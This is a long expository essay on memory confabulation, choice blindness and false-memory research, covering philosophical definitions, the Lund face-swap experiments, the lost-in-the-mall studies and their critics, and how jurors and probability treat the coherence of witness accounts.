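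Defining confabulation as false makes the diagnosis depend on facts outside the patient. If SD had won a race the day before, his statement about winning would have been true, yet his memory would have been working just as badly. Such cases may be rare, and the definition is probably good enough for most clinical purposes.

The philosopher William Hirstein replaced falsity with ill-groundedness in his definition of confabulation. In his view, a person confabulates if she makes and believes an ill-grounded claim, is confident of it, and doesn't know that it is ill-grounded although she should. A patient who told a false story but doubted it would therefore not be confabulating. Bernecker objects to the word "should", because people can hardly have a duty to know something they have no way of finding out. His most serious objection is that real memories can be ill-grounded too, while some confabulations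 are not. He imagines a woman whose friends have shown her plausible but misleading evidence for the wrong year of President Kennedy's assassination. She still remembers the right year, but she is no longer justified in believing it. A confabulation, by contrast, can fit well with everything else the patient believes, and some philosophers count that as justification.

### A missing link or an unreliable process

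Sarah Robins and Bernecker define confabulation by what caused the account. They hold the causal theory of memory, which says that a person remembers an event only if her experience of it helped to produce her present memory in the right way. For Robins, this means the person must have kept some information from the event, and someone who confabulates has kept none from the event she claims to remember. SD's story contained pieces of real experiences, but they came from other days, so it counts as a confabulation.

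Bernecker's version requires that a different experience would have produced a different memory. He imagines Jane, who is so depressed that her memory turns every friendly meeting into an unfriendly one. She meets Jennifer, who really is unfriendly, and her later memory of the meeting is accurate. The experience helped cause that memory, but Jane would have the same memory if Jennifer had been friendly, so on Bernecker's view Jane does not remember that Jennifer was unfriendly.

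Michaelian rejects the causal theory. He holds that remembering is a way of imagining the past, and that what makes it remembering is that the process is reliable, at least under normal conditions. A person confabulates when the process is unreliable. In *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, he first sets out four possibilities:

| | Reliable process | Unreliable process |
|---|---|---|
| True account | Remembering | True confabulation |
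| False account | Misremembering | False confabulation |

Bernecker replies that this does not explain why memories match past events so often if no causal link connects the two. Michaelian (2018), in *Confabulating as Unreliable Imagining*, answers that most remembering does use information from the event, though it need not. When such information is missing, general knowledge and memories of other events can keep the imagined version close to the truth.

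This answer works for a routine breakfast but not for most crimes. In testimony, a process that uses nothing from the event will therefore rarely be reliable, so the two definitions should usually agree.

### Three test cases

The first test is an account that happens to be true. Bernecker uses a story that C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher published in 1966. A man called Kent has a car accident, and a second accident erases his memory of the first. A hypnotist then makes him believe that he was in an accident at a certain time and place, and by coincidence the description matches the first accident. Bernecker counts this as a true confabulation because Kent's belief doesn't depend on what he experienced. Robins's original definition excluded this case because it required a confabulation to be false, though she has since accepted that confabulations can be true.

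Now suppose the hypnotist would have given Kent the belief only if it was true. Kent's memory would then depend on the accident, by way of the hypnotist. Bernecker is inclined to accept that such indirect links can count as remembering, provided the memory would change with the original experience across a wide range of possible changes. Many people will find this hard to believe, since Kent has only learned what someone else put into his mind.

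The second test is a false account from a reliable process. In a well-known experiment, people study a list of related words such as "hospital", "sick" and "nurse", and later remember seeing "doctor", which was not on it. Robins and Michaelian both call this misremembering. Robins does so because people could not make this mistake unless they remembered the theme of the list, and Michaelian because it is an occasional error by a system that gets most of the words right.

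Robins and Michaelian disagree about cases where a damaged memory keeps a small piece of the event. Michaelian imagines a patient who correctly recalls that he talked to his wife yesterday, but whose faulty memory supplies the wrong topic and place. Robins's definition counts this as misremembering because some information survived. Michaelian thinks it is plainly confabulation, and would be even if the invented details turned out to be true. His view seems better here, since one surviving detail does little to make the rest of the account trustworthy.

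Robins and Michaelian also disagree about the people whom Loftus and Pickrell convinced that they had been lost in a shopping mall. Robins treats them as a typical example of confabulation because no such event took place. Michaelian says that their memory was working properly. They had imagined the event at the experimenters' request and later mistook it for something they had experienced. SD, however, was trying to recall a real day and retrieved the wrong material. The distinction is useful because better questions about where a memory came from might help the people in the mall study but would probably do little for SD.

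People often remember seeing slightly more of a scene than a picture showed, an effect called boundary extension. What they add is usually a good guess about what lay beyond the edge. Bernecker argues that this is a reliable confabulation, which would refute Michaelian's definition. Michaelian replies that healthy people do this all the time, and that if it counted as confabulation, so would a large share of ordinary memory. Bernecker's paper supports this reply, because it lists boundary extension among the processes that keep a memory true when they work properly, and confabulation among those that do not.

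The third test is relearning. Someone forgets a trip, reads about it in her diary and then seems to remember it. Her account is accurate only if the diary is. Robins's two conditions, accuracy and retained information, cannot separate relearning from confabulation, because in both the person has retained nothing from the event and the account may be true or false. Michaelian therefore adds a third condition for confabulation, that the person must contribute some of the content herself. This excludes the diary reader, who adds nothing to what she read, but includes patients who make up a good deal of their accounts.

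Bernecker answers that relearning is not a memory error. The reader has acquired the information again, and she makes a mistake only if she thinks she is remembering the trip itself. Michaelian largely accepts this in his 2018 paper. Dean relearned dates from his newspaper clippings, but he told the senators how he had done it. A witness who forgot that she had read the clippings would sound the same, and the senators might have taken her account as independent confirmation of the newspapers.

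### Failed monitoring

Neither the causal link nor the reliability of the process explains why patients believe what they say. Michaelian (2018) discusses this question using the case of Schnider's patient Mrs B, who invented events, falsely recognised people and believed she still had obligations from her past. According to Schnider, she was as convinced of all this as a healthy person would be. Michaelian concludes that her memory produced mostly false material and that her monitoring failed to catch it.

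He therefore classifies people by both processes:

| | Reliable memory | Unreliable memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable monitoring | Healthy people | Partial confabulators, who reject most of what their memory wrongly produces |
| Unreliable monitoring | People who tend to reject good memories | Full confabulators, such as Mrs B |

Michaelian also divides each group by luck, since a reliable process sometimes gets things wrong and an unreliable one sometimes gets them right. This gives 16 combinations, and he admits some may never occur. He does not think failed monitoring is strictly necessary for confabulation, so he differs from Hirstein, who requires the patient to be confident.

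In this scheme, monitoring can detect only features that tend to go with a reliable process, so it cannot tell directly whether a memory is true. A partial confabulator's doubts are worth taking seriously, because she still has a working check on her memory. Mrs B's certainty is very weak evidence that her memory is accurate, though she might sound no different from a reliable witness to a listener who has just met her.

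These definitions are hard to use in diagnosis because both depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Bernecker's depends on whether the patient would remember something else if she had experienced something else, and Michaelian's depends on how often the same process would give a correct result. Bernecker suggests that experiments can investigate such questions indirectly, by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes with it. For instance, researchers could show a patient different films on different days and check whether her accounts differ accordingly.

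### Whether confabulation requires a fault

Baysan (2018) objects to the causal definition in *Memory, Confabulation, and Epistemic Failure*. Robins says that a person confabulates when the event did not happen, the memory matches no event and no suitable causal link connects the two. Baysan argues that some memory states meet all three conditions without being confabulations. A memory state is a confabulation only if the failure is also a failing of the person or of her memory system.

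To see why this might matter, suppose a skilled deceiver plants a detailed false memory in a healthy woman who has taken every reasonable care. The event never happened, so her memory can't match it or be linked to it. Yet it seems odd to class her with Mrs B, because the fault lies with the deceiver.

Robins could reply that her definition applies to individual memories, not whole memory systems. She holds that someone with a healthy memory can confabulate in unusual circumstances, just as someone with healthy eyes can hallucinate. On that view, the deceived woman has confabulated, though neither she nor her brain is at fault. Michaelian can accept Baysan's requirement more easily, because he already treats clinical confabulation as the result of a malfunction. The choice of definition depends on its purpose, since Robins's suits a theory of what remembering is and Baysan's is closer to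 what a doctor means by a symptom.

### Whether false memories can help people know things

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti calls an error epistemically innocent if it brings a benefit to the person's knowledge or understanding that she could not otherwise have had. Misremembering is a good candidate, because the flexible process that leads people to falsely remember "doctor" also lets them imagine future events, and they could not have that ability without some risk of misremembering. In *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions*, Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2018) extend the idea to patients.

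Bortolotti has also argued that everyday confabulations can help people maintain their sense of who they are and of being in charge of their actions. That is a psychological benefit, which doesn't by itself show that confabulation helps anyone to know more. The psychiatrist's confabulation may have helped her hold on to a true belief, that she had spent her career treating patients. But the error would be innocent only if she couldn't have kept that belief without it, and an amnesic patient who doesn't confabulate might keep it too. A patient who goes on talking about her life also gives her family a chance to correct her, but confabulating patients often don't accept corrections.

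Michaelian calls clinical confabulation "epistemically culpable", meaning that the errors come from deficient memory and monitoring rather than being just a side effect of a system that works well, not that patients are to blame. He allows that the errors would qualify as innocent if they brought benefits that patients could get in no other way, but insists that they would still be culpable to some degree. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to judge an error by its source or by its effects. The two judgments can differ, because a damaged memory could produce an error that does the patient some good.

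## People who explain choices they did not make

People with healthy memories can also give confident accounts of things that did not happen, sometimes within seconds. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, secretly handed them the photograph of the other face, and asked why they had chosen it. Most of the time, people gave reasons without remarking on the change. The researchers call this choice blindness. These people were explaining why they had made a choice, whereas John Dean and the Challenger students were describing what had happened.

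### The swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested 120 people in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), but left out two who saw through a badly performed trick. Each person looked at 15 pairs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the two cards face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For six of the pairs, the participant picked up the card and explained the choice.

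In three of those six cases, the experimenter gave the participant the wrong card. He had hidden a card showing the other face behind the visible card, and he slid the hidden one across while his sleeve covered the one in front. The participant lost sight of the faces for about two seconds.

People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed odd, then revealed the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have noticed a swap could pick out the suspicious photographs. Even when these later detections were counted generously, people noticed at most 26% of the swaps. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than those given two or five seconds, but even with the less similar faces they noticed no more than 27% at the time.

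Before revealing the trick, the researchers described it as a hypothetical experiment to people who had voiced no suspicion. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% believed they would notice such a swap.

Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between those given for real choices and those given for swapped ones. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

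Some of the explanations must have been invented, because they mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers give the example of someone who chose a dark-haired woman and then explained the choice by saying they loved blondes. Other explanations could only have been about the original choice. For example, someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had chosen the picture because of the woman's smile. The rest were too general to match to either face.

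### The wording of real and invented reasons

The raters might have missed subtler signs of invention, so the group collected new explanations and analysed their wording. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) gave 80 people four seconds to choose a face from each pair. This time people noticed 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers removed those cases and some unusable recordings, which left 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. People who simply gave their reasons used about 20 words on average, and those the experimenter encouraged to keep talking for up to a minute used 97.

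| Number per 100 words | Real choice, short | Swapped choice, short | Real choice, long | Swapped choice, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges such as "I think" | 6.0 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Fillers such as "um" | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Silences of over half a second | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Nouns | 9.1 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| Positive adjectives | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.7 |

The researchers compared the explanations on more than 30 measures and found only two statistically significant differences. In the long explanations, people used more nouns and more positive adjectives about faces they had really chosen. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 30 tests. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 explanations, and neither is significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. With the same methods, the researchers found more than twenty differences between men's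 and women's explanations, so the methods were sensitive enough to detect some effects.

Failing to find differences does not prove that there are none. Silences were twice as common in the short explanations of swapped choices, but they varied so much that this could be chance. Any difference in hedging, however, is likely to be small. Hedges were about 8% more common after a swap (a likelihood ratio of 1.08), so a listener could learn almost nothing from them about whether a choice had been swapped.

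In the Stockholm film studies, by contrast, hedges and long pauses accompanied errors. The difference in tasks may explain this. The Stockholm witnesses had to search their memories for details, whereas the people in Lund were holding a photograph and could find reasons by looking at it. That would be about as easy for a face they had rejected as for one they had chosen. The Lund researchers also excluded swaps that people noticed, and those people may have hesitated most.

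### Nisbett and Wilson's stockings

The Lund group was following up an older claim by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by took part in what looked like a consumer survey. An interviewer showed them four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality, and why.

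Although the four pairs were identical, people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether it could have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson were not sure why position mattered, but suggested that shoppers tend to look at everything before choosing.

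Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also admit choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may only be stating why people generally enjoy parties. She will often be right, just as a man asked what he ate last Wednesday will often be right if he names his usual breakfast. But her account could be true without drawing on any special knowledge of her own mind.

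If so, an outsider should be able to explain her behaviour just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and judge her intelligence, her flexibility, how sympathetic she would be and how much they liked her. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The women then said how much each fact had influenced their judgements. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how much such facts would influence them.

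The women who had read the file and the outsiders gave very similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were accurate about how the facts affected judgements of intelligence. Their answers correlated with the real effects at 0.94 for the readers and 0.98 for the outsiders. For the other three judgements, the readers' correlations were only -0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly.

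This is a better test of people's access to their own mental processes than the stocking study, because it compares them with outsiders who could not have had that access. But each correlation compares averages for only five facts, so the low ones are very imprecise. Averages also cannot show whether individual women knew what had influenced them. Critics reanalysed the data, argued that the original statistical tests were inappropriate, and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their mental processes.

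### Split-brain patients

Some striking invented explanations come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient, known as P.S., two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, received a picture of a chicken claw, and the right half received a snowy scene. When he had to point to related pictures, his right hand, controlled by the left half, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel.

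The shovel went with the snow, but the speaking half of P.S.'s brain had not seen any snow. When the researchers asked about his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga later used the term "interpreter" for a system in the left half of the brain that, in his view, constantly makes up explanations for what a person does.

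The researchers knew why P.S. had chosen the shovel, so they could be confident that his explanation was wrong. His case shows that a person can give a sensible reason without apparent difficulty when the real one is unavailable to them. It does not show how often healthy people do this, because the surgery had cut his speech off from information that the halves of a healthy brain can share.

### From an unnoticed swap to unknown reasons

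Choice blindness seems to bring the problem much closer to ordinary life. One could argue from it as follows:

1. People do not notice that they have received the face they rejected.
2. If they knew why they had chosen the first face, they would notice, because their reasons would not fit the second.
3. They therefore do not know their reasons, and they make up the ones they give.
4. Their reasons for real choices sound the same, so they make those up too.

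The conclusion is that people generally lack access to their own reasons. Johansson and colleagues mention a similar conclusion only as a radical reading of their results. The conclusion depends on every step of the argument, and each step is open to doubt.

### Whether people notice the swap

People may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes an experiment in which people's pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported a swap. The researchers take this as evidence that people detected the swaps but hesitated to mention them. However, pupils can widen without the person knowing why, so the result does not show that everyone knew what had happened.

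Social pressure does seem to affect whether people report a mismatch. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which people were given hints about how competent the experimenter was. They reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. They may have felt freer to speak up, or they may have checked the photographs more carefully.

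Reluctance to object is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled out the possibility that people were simply afraid to speak up. The interviews are not conclusive, because someone who had politely explained the wrong photograph might be embarrassed to admit it later. Vogel's thesis at Lund provides stronger evidence that people miss false feedback, since some participants missed it even after he had told them to look for it.

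If some people noticed that they had not made the choice but explained it anyway, they were being polite rather than confabulating, because they knew the account was false. That would weaken the case against self-knowledge, but a listener would still hear a normal-sounding but false explanation.

### Whether memory or preference changes

A person might know why she chose a face and then forget which face it was. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tested this by having 88 people rate how likeable 20 faces were on a ten-point scale. The researchers later asked people to explain some of their ratings, three of which they had secretly changed by three points. People missed about 41% of the changes. When told that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, people gave the false rating in only 3% of cases.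 They remembered the original ratings no better when they had noticed the change than when they had missed it.

So forgetting does not explain why people missed the changes in that experiment. But a changed rating is a smaller change than a different face, and the warning may have prompted people to search their memories again. In an experiment with swapped pictures, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often remembered the swapped choice as their own.

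The swap may also change what people like. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that in earlier studies people came to prefer a rejected option within seconds of receiving it as their choice. Someone who now likes the second face could be giving her real reasons for liking it, and be wrong only in thinking that she preferred it all along. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, ask how far the effect shows self-ignorance and compare two interpretations. On one, which they call choice error, the person is mistaken about what she chose. She could make that mistake and still have known her reasons when she made the choice.

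### Whether the reasons are wholly invented

A person's reasons for choosing one face may also fit the face swapped in for it. After one swap, a participant in the 2006 study explained the choice by saying "I like big eyes". The participant may well like big eyes, and that preference may have influenced the original choice too. If both women had large eyes, the participant would have had no mismatch in that feature to notice. An explanation can therefore combine real knowledge of one's tastes with a mistaken inference about how they applied to a particular choice.

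Some of the explanations people gave in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments may also have been right. In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions. For example, the pair "ocean" and "moon" was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers, and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". But since 10% gave the expected answer without any prompting, about half of the prompted students who gave it would probably have done so anyway. For them, a mother's detergent could be the right explanation. Even for the others, it may have been one cause among several. Nisbett and Wilson accept that participants may often have been right that something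 else influenced them more.

*Telling Just What We Know (2025)* objects that the stocking experiment tests the wrong thing. It argues that introspection should reveal the process of deciding, not everything that caused the decision, so a shopper could know how she reached her decision without knowing that the stockings' position had affected it. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it does not help someone who wants to know why the shopper chose those stockings. A court that asks why a police officer stopped a driver also wants to know about influences the officer did not notice.

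Different processes can produce similar explanations, just as an honest witness and a well-prepared liar can tell similar stories. The similarity between real and invented reasons is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the same processes produce both, as James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggest they may in a commentary on the 2006 paper by Johansson and colleagues. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a parallel gap between report and process in AI systems. The Lund researchers also had no independent record of why people made their real choices, only of which face they chose, so they could show that some explanations of swapped choices were false but not that any explanation of a real choice was true.

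### Later experiments and guided questioning

The effect extends beyond faces on cards. In the Lund group's early computer versions, 20 people noticed 19% of swaps between abstract patterns, 22 people noticed 32% of swaps between women's faces, and 18 people noticed 37% of swaps between men's faces. Eye-tracking in the third version confirmed that participants had looked at the pictures both before and after choosing. Other researchers have extended the method to moral and political attitudes, and *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies it to investments and pensions.

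How often people miss a swap depends on the conditions. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that people miss more swaps when the faces look sad. Guided questioning can have a much larger effect. In one replication of the card trick, an expert helped people describe how they had made some of their choices, and these people detected 80% of the swaps. The researchers agreed with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but concluded that the right kind of attention can make people aware of it.

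The detection rate alone does not support that conclusion. Someone who describes a choice in detail will probably remember the chosen face better, and could use that memory to spot the swap without knowing any more about why she preferred it. To test whether the guidance improves people's explanations, researchers would need to influence choices in a known way, as Nisbett and Wilson did, and see whether guided participants name that influence more often than outsiders guess it.

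## How readers judge a witness's account, and what coherence adds

People who rated explanations for the Lund group could not tell which ones followed a swapped photograph. Jurors have a similar problem when a witness honestly believes an account that may be wrong. They can look for signs of effort, such as the hedges and long pauses that accompanied errors in the Stockholm film studies. They can also consider how much detail the witness gives, whether her story makes sense and whether she has told it the same way before.

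### Judging statements in a transcript

Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2021), in *Judging the accuracy of eyewitness testimonies using retrieval effort cues*, asked people to judge from transcripts whether witnesses' statements were accurate. Readers did better than chance in both experiments, though the task was difficult. The first experiment compared police detectives, police students and lay people and found no significant difference between them, although earlier studies had found one. Detectives may gain little from experience because they seldom learn which details of a statement were wrong.

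Telling readers about effort cues had a significant effect only in the second experiment, perhaps because readers already relied on the cues to some extent. Relying on effort cues alone would have worked at least as well as readers' own judgement, and at best substantially better. Readers probably mixed the cues with less useful impressions, such as how plausible a detail sounded. Even a reader who relied entirely on the cues would make many mistakes, because in *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* they were only weak signs of error.

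### Trivial detail and the order of a story

Irrelevant details can also sway readers. Bell and Loftus (1989), in *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom*, gave mock jurors a summary of a robbery and murder trial. In some versions a witness named the items the culprit had picked up in the shop, and in others she said only that he had picked up a few things. The details affected judgements of guilt even when they were unrelated to the culprit. They were especially persuasive when an opposing witness admitted she could not remember them. Jurors seem to have inferred that a witness who remembered the items must also remember the culprit's face.

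Shedler and Manis (1986) found a similar effect in a mock custody case. All the jurors read the same arguments for and against a mother, but the researchers added vivid details to one side or the other, such as her son's Darth Vader toothbrush. Jurors rated her fitness as a parent 5.8 out of 10 when the favourable arguments had the extra details and 4.3 when the unfavourable ones did.

A witness with a good memory for shopping may also have a good memory for faces, since a clear view may help them remember more of everything. But attention to one thing can come at the expense of another. Wells and Leippe (1981) staged a theft and found that witnesses who correctly identified the thief remembered less about the surroundings than witnesses who picked an innocent person. When a cross-examiner exposed these gaps in their memory, mock jurors trusted the accurate witnesses less.

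Detail also gives an account more ways to be wrong. "He bought a drink and some tissues" cannot be more probable than "he bought a drink", because the first statement is true only if the second is. A detailed story can still deserve more belief if people with accurate memories tell such stories more often than people with inaccurate ones. Researchers have to establish whether they do by checking accounts against a record of what happened.

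The order in which jurors hear evidence also affects their verdicts. Pennington and Hastie (1988) presented the evidence from a murder trial either in the order of events, so that it formed a story, or witness by witness. When the prosecution's evidence came as a story and the defence's did not, 78% of mock jurors voted to convict. When the formats were reversed, 31% did. The evidence was the same, so the difference came from how easily jurors could put together a coherent account.

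### How researchers implant a memory

To learn whether people can recognise a sincere account of something that never happened, researchers need a supply of such accounts. Loftus and Pickrell's shopping-mall experiment is the best-known source. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated it with 123 people in Ireland:

1. An older relative described three real events from the participant's childhood and the family's usual shopping trips. The researchers excluded 63 people whose relatives thought they might really have been lost.
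2. The researchers used these details to write a false story. In one, the five-year-old participant ran ahead to the sweets aisle of a named shop, lost sight of their mother and cried until an elderly lady helped. Participants read this along with the real events and wrote down what they remembered of each.
3. One to two weeks later, an interviewer asked about all the events over a video call and encouraged participants to keep trying, with prompts such as "it might come back to you".
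4. The interviewer repeated this after another week or two.

Coders who read the answers judged that 15% of participants remembered something about the false event at the written stage, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second. One participant, who had previously remembered nothing, described running downstairs into a clothes shop and meeting a grey-haired woman in a navy skirt. The participant found it odd to remember the skirt.

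*Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) summarises Hyman and Kleinknecht's theory of how a false memory forms. In their view, a person must accept that a suggested event is plausible, construct an image or story of it, and then mistake that construction for a memory. Repeated interviews would encourage the second and third steps. By the second interview, a participant may have pictured the event several times, and the picture may come to mind without any sign of where it came from.

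### The dispute over how often it works

The 35% figure counts partial false memories as well as full ones. Coders classed 10 of the 43 false memories as full and 33 as partial, and a participant needed to recall only a small part of the event to count as having a partial memory. The first two coders often disagreed about which category applied. When the researchers asked participants directly, only 14% said they remembered the event, though another 52% said they believed it had happened.

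Andrews and Brewin, in *Lost in the Mall?* (2024), reanalysed the 43 transcripts. On average, people explicitly recalled fewer than two of six details from the false story, such as crying and meeting an elderly woman. Of the people with supposedly full memories, 20% did not recall being lost, nor did 58% of those with partial memories. About half described similar experiences that may have been real, such as getting lost somewhere else. Drouin and colleagues report that Andrews and Brewin concluded the true rate of implanted memories might be as low as 4%.

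Szojka (2025), in *Is It Time To Leave The Shopping Mall Behind*, similarly distinguishes a false memory of an entire event from a flawed memory, which gets details of a real event wrong. Many children get lost in shops, and a parent may never have known or may have forgotten. Murphy and colleagues had anticipated that some participants might really have been lost. They found only three people who reported the memory from the start and kept to it after learning that the story was invented. Excluding them lowers the false memory rate from 35% to 33%. But this test would miss someone who gradually recalled a different occasion and then accepted the researchers' explanation.

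Wade, Loftus and others replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* that memory is reconstructive, so a false memory should contain pieces of real ones. This is a fair objection to treating every resemblance to a real event as proof that the memory was real. Murphy and Greene also criticised the count of six details, because it gives the participant's age as much weight as the fact of being lost, and none of the people with full memories mentioned their age. But someone who doesn't recall being lost can hardly count as remembering it, whatever weight the other details get.

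Experiments with rarer events help here. Drouin and colleagues describe one in which researchers showed 20 people childhood photographs of themselves, edited to place them in a hot air balloon. By the third interview, coders judged that half had some memory of the ride, including four with a clear one. People are much less likely to have forgotten a real balloon ride than a real scare in a shop. With only 20 people, though, the experiment gives a poor estimate of how often the method works.

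Estimates of how often people form false memories of more serious events also depend on the definition used. Shaw and Porter reported in 2015 that 70% of people they questioned about a crime supposedly committed in their teens developed false memories of committing it. Wade and colleagues recoded the same data and got 26% to 30%, because many participants seemed only to accept that the event had happened or to imagine it. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review by Brewin and Andrews, adds that some of the "crimes" resembled ordinary teenage scuffles, so real memories may have contributed. A pooled analysis of eight studies of various events found false memories in about 30% of people, or 22% when partial false memories were excluded.

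### Whether observers can recognise an implanted memory

Murphy and colleagues showed transcripts from the second interview to 1,006 mock jurors, without warning them that any memories might be false. Each juror read one account of the false event and answered whether it had happened.

| What the participant reported | Jurors who thought the event happened |
|---|---|
| Remembering it | 70% |
| Believing it without remembering it | 60% |
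| Neither | 58% |

The researchers conclude that implanted memories can convince observers. The table supports that, but it also shows that most jurors believed the event had happened even when the participant did not. They may have trusted the interviewer, who spoke of "the time that you got lost". Belief among jurors was only about 12 percentage points higher when the participant claimed to remember the event than when the participant neither remembered it nor believed in it. If Andrews and Brewin are right that many participants had really been lost at some time, some of the jurors who believed them were nearly right.

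These figures do not show whether jurors can tell true memories from false ones, because Murphy and colleagues report the ratings only for the false event. Other evidence from the study suggests that there were differences to notice. Among the 18 people who reported a false memory at the written stage, descriptions averaged 83 words for true events and 44 for the false one. At the end, people with false memories rated their ease of access at 3.2 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for their true memories. Ease was therefore a useful sign to the participants themselves, but many of the true events were stories that their families often told, so the ease may have come partly from practice.

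In *Do False Memories Look Real?*, Shaw (2020) removed some of these differences. She chose videos of eight people from the 2015 experiment, each of whom recalled one true and one false event at similar length. Each observer watched both videos of one person and judged after each video whether the event had happened.

| | True memories judged correctly | False memories judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
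| Study 1 (124 observers) | 61% | 57% |
| Study 2 (82 observers) | 63% | 44% |

Shaw concludes that observers cannot reliably identify false memories. Her statistical tests support this for false memories taken alone, though only weakly in the first study. Across both videos, however, observers in the first study were right 59% of the time, which looks better than chance. They accepted 61% of true memories and 43% of false ones, so they were about 1.4 times as likely to accept a true memory as a false one. In the second study the ratio was only about 1.1.

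The observers were also told that one of the videos was false and asked to say which. In the first study 65% chose correctly, but in the second only 32% did, significantly worse than chance. A stable skill in observers would hardly explain this reversal. Some observers in the second study had only sound or only pictures, and with only eight speakers, a few misleading ones could have a large effect. Shaw also matched true and false accounts by length, which may have made her observers' task harder than it usually is.

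Training may not help much with the most convincing false accounts. Blandon-Gitlin, Pezdek and colleagues (2009) tested criteria-based content analysis, in which trained judges score an account for features such as amount of detail. True accounts scored higher than accounts of suggested events, but the difference was not significant for people who had developed a full memory of the suggested event. These are the people a court is most likely to find persuasive.

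### When agreement makes an account more probable

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that several rather unreliable witnesses can make a story very probable if they tell it independently. Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects is guilty. A witness names the culprit half the time and otherwise names one of the nine innocent suspects at random.

If she names Smith, the chance of her doing so is 1/2 if he is guilty and 1/18 if he is innocent, since half of the time she makes an error and a ninth of her errors fall on him. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9. Smith's prior odds of guilt are 1 to 9, so her testimony gives:

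- One witness: 1/9 × 9 = 1, or even odds. Smith is 50% likely to be guilty.
- Two independent witnesses who agree: 1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9, or odds of 9 to 1. Smith is 90% likely to be guilty.
- A second witness who merely copies the first: 1/9 × 9 × 1 = 1. Smith is still 50% likely to be guilty.

Two witnesses are independent here if, once we fix who the culprit is, one's answer doesn't change the probability of the other's. Independent witnesses will rarely make the same mistake, because each wrong answer could name any of nine people. A witness who copies repeats the first answer, so the two are equally likely to agree whether that answer is right or wrong.

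Even a little copying makes agreement between witnesses weaker evidence. A 10% chance that the second witness simply repeats the first lowers the probability of Smith's guilt after they agree from 90% to 79%, and a 50% chance lowers it to 59%. Witnesses can also make the same mistake without talking to each other. If everyone who errs picks Smith because the police lit his photograph better than the rest, witnesses are as likely to name him when he is innocent as when he is guilty, and their agreement would be no evidence of his guilt, however many of them there were.

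Agreement between witnesses also counts as evidence only if the witnesses have some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that agreement could make reports credible even if none had any credibility of its own. Michael Huemer (1997) showed that this fails for independent witnesses. If each witness names a suspect purely at random, every report has a likelihood ratio of 1. The product of those ratios is also 1, so their agreement doesn't make the suspect's guilt any more likely.

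### The parts of a single story

The details of a story can support one another much as separate witnesses do. If a witness says that the robber limped, leaned on the counter and left slowly, each detail makes the others more plausible. But all three come from one person. If she mistook the robber for a neighbour who limps, she may have filled in the leaning and the slow exit to match. The details would then fit together even if the robber didn't limp, so their agreement would be closer to witnesses copying one another than to independent testimony.

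Memory research has found that people fill gaps from general knowledge, so the added details can fit the rest of an account even when they are wrong. This is why people misremember where a toaster was in a kitchen. Dean's account of 15 September was coherent partly because several of its details could have come from one idea, that Nixon admired his work and Dean had modestly accepted the praise. In the mall experiments, researchers gave participants a coherent story before the participants remembered anything.

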